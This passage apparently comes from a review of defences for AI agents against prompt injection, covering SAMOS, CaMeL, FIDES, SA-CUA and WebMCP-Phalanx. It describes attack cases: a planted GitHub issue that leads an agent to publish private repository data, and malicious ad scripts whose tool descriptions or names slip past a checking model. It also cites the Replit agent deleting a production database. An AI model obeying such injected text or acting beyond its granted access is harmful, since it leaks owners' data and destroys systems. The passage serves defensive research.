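To deal with combinations, a host has to track where information came from and where it is going, which computer scientists call information-flow control. In an example from Ntousakis, a user asks an agent to fix the reported issues in a public GitHub repository. An attacker posts an issue asking the agent to read all of the author's other repositories and add personal details to the public project's front page. The agent opens a private repository and publishes what it finds there, even though every tool works exactly as described.

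SAMOS sends all tool calls through a gateway, a program between the host and the servers. Each tool has one label for how confidential its sources are and another for how confidential its destinations are. After the agent reads the public issue, the gateway marks the session as public and blocks the attempt to open a private repository. The same rule would block a user who wanted the agent to consult private notes while working on a public issue.

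The labels have only two levels, high and low, and somebody has to assign them to each tool by hand. One GitHub tool reads both public and private files, so it has no single correct label. Its developer could split it into two tools, or the tool could report the confidentiality of each file it opens. The second option again depends on the tool reporting accurately. SAMOS assumes that tools behave as labelled, so it protects against outsiders who manipulate an agent through correctly labelled tools, but not against a mislabelled tool. If the deployer assigns the labels, the developer can't falsify them, but the deployer still has to find out what the tool does.

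Two other systems, CaMeL and FIDES, label individual pieces of data instead of whole tools. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) explains that both divide the work between two language models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools. Each system also tracks which values came from untrusted sources and blocks important actions that depend on them. CaMeL plans the task before any outside text arrives, while FIDES hides untrusted tool results from the privileged model as it works. A false statement in an untrusted result can still produce a wrong answer, but it can't easily make the agent send money or delete files.

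### Deciding what to trust first

These systems can be only as reliable as their initial labels. This is a particular problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because a web page can display the site's own buttons beside a stranger's comment. Seip and colleagues' system, SA-CUA, first hides the whole screen from the privileged model. A language model then sees the page's structure with the text removed and proposes rules for which parts to reveal. A further check on the actual text drops any rule that would reveal something the site's operator didn't write.

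The final check can only remove trust, so an attacker who writes "this comment is official" can't get the comment revealed. If the check wrongly drops a rule, the agent can't see a harmless button, which may stop it from finishing the task but doesn't expose it to an attack. With one model, SA-CUA revealed no untrusted free text in the researchers' tests. An earlier system that starts with everything visible and hides what looks untrusted failed to hide 44.1% of such text.

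Sometimes an agent needs a value that appears only in untrusted text, such as the name of a software package recommended in a forum. In SA-CUA, a component that hasn't seen the forum's answer uses trusted sources to form an expectation of the name, and the agent can use the forum's name if it matches. An attacker can make this comparison fail, but can't get an arbitrary name accepted.

*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a case where the initial label grants too much trust. WebMCP is a draft web standard that lets pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. A page often includes scripts from advertisers and analytics companies, and the browser treats them all as having the same origin as the site itself. With Phalanx, the browser issues an unforgeable credential to each script that registers a tool, and only the credential's holder can change or remove that tool.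 This reduced the success rate of attacks that replaced or removed another script's tool from 100% to zero.

But a malicious advertising script can register its own tool and receive a valid credential, so the tool passes Phalanx's origin check. When the agent relied on the labels alone, 71 of 80 attacks hidden in tool descriptions succeeded, compared with 69 of 80 without a defence. The researchers suggest that the labels misled the agent by marking malicious tools as trusted, but a difference of two attacks could easily be chance.

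Adding a second model to read the descriptions stopped all 80 attacks. But an attacker who knew that model's instructions and could see which attempts worked got 15 of 16 attacks past it by moving the deception from the tool's description into its name. Lee and colleagues conclude that browsers need a reliable way to identify individual scripts, and that sites should declare which ones they trust. The site's operator can make that declaration more reliably than the advertiser, because the operator chose to load the script and has less to gain from misdescribing it.

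Phalanx also monitors what tools do. If a tool declared read-only sends data over the network, the browser downgrades the tool's label to untrusted. The downgrade comes only after the data has left, so an attacker who needs just one successful call loses nothing.

### Setup and lost function

Strict separation can prevent an agent from doing much of its work. On one test of computer use, a version of CaMeL adapted for screens completed 18.5% of tasks, because its planning model has no access to what is on the screen. SA-CUA completed 86.2% with the same underlying model, and no attack succeeded. But SA-CUA requires users to list the websites and contacts they trust before they start, and its security guarantee doesn't cover a trusted site that an attacker has taken over.

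Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 agent products offered trust labels for data as of April 2026, although eight of the academic papers they reviewed had proposed such labels. They counted only features that users can see, so a product could still apply labels internally. They attribute the gap mainly to how hard labeling is for users, who would have to think about where each piece of data came from.

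Companies have preferred to ask users for approval, as 15 of the products do, or to let them set boundaries. Both safeguards can weaken with use, because people tire of the prompts and each click on "always allow" widens the agent's permissions, which usually aren't narrowed again. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which the coding agent Replit deleted a company's production database. They trace it to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work.
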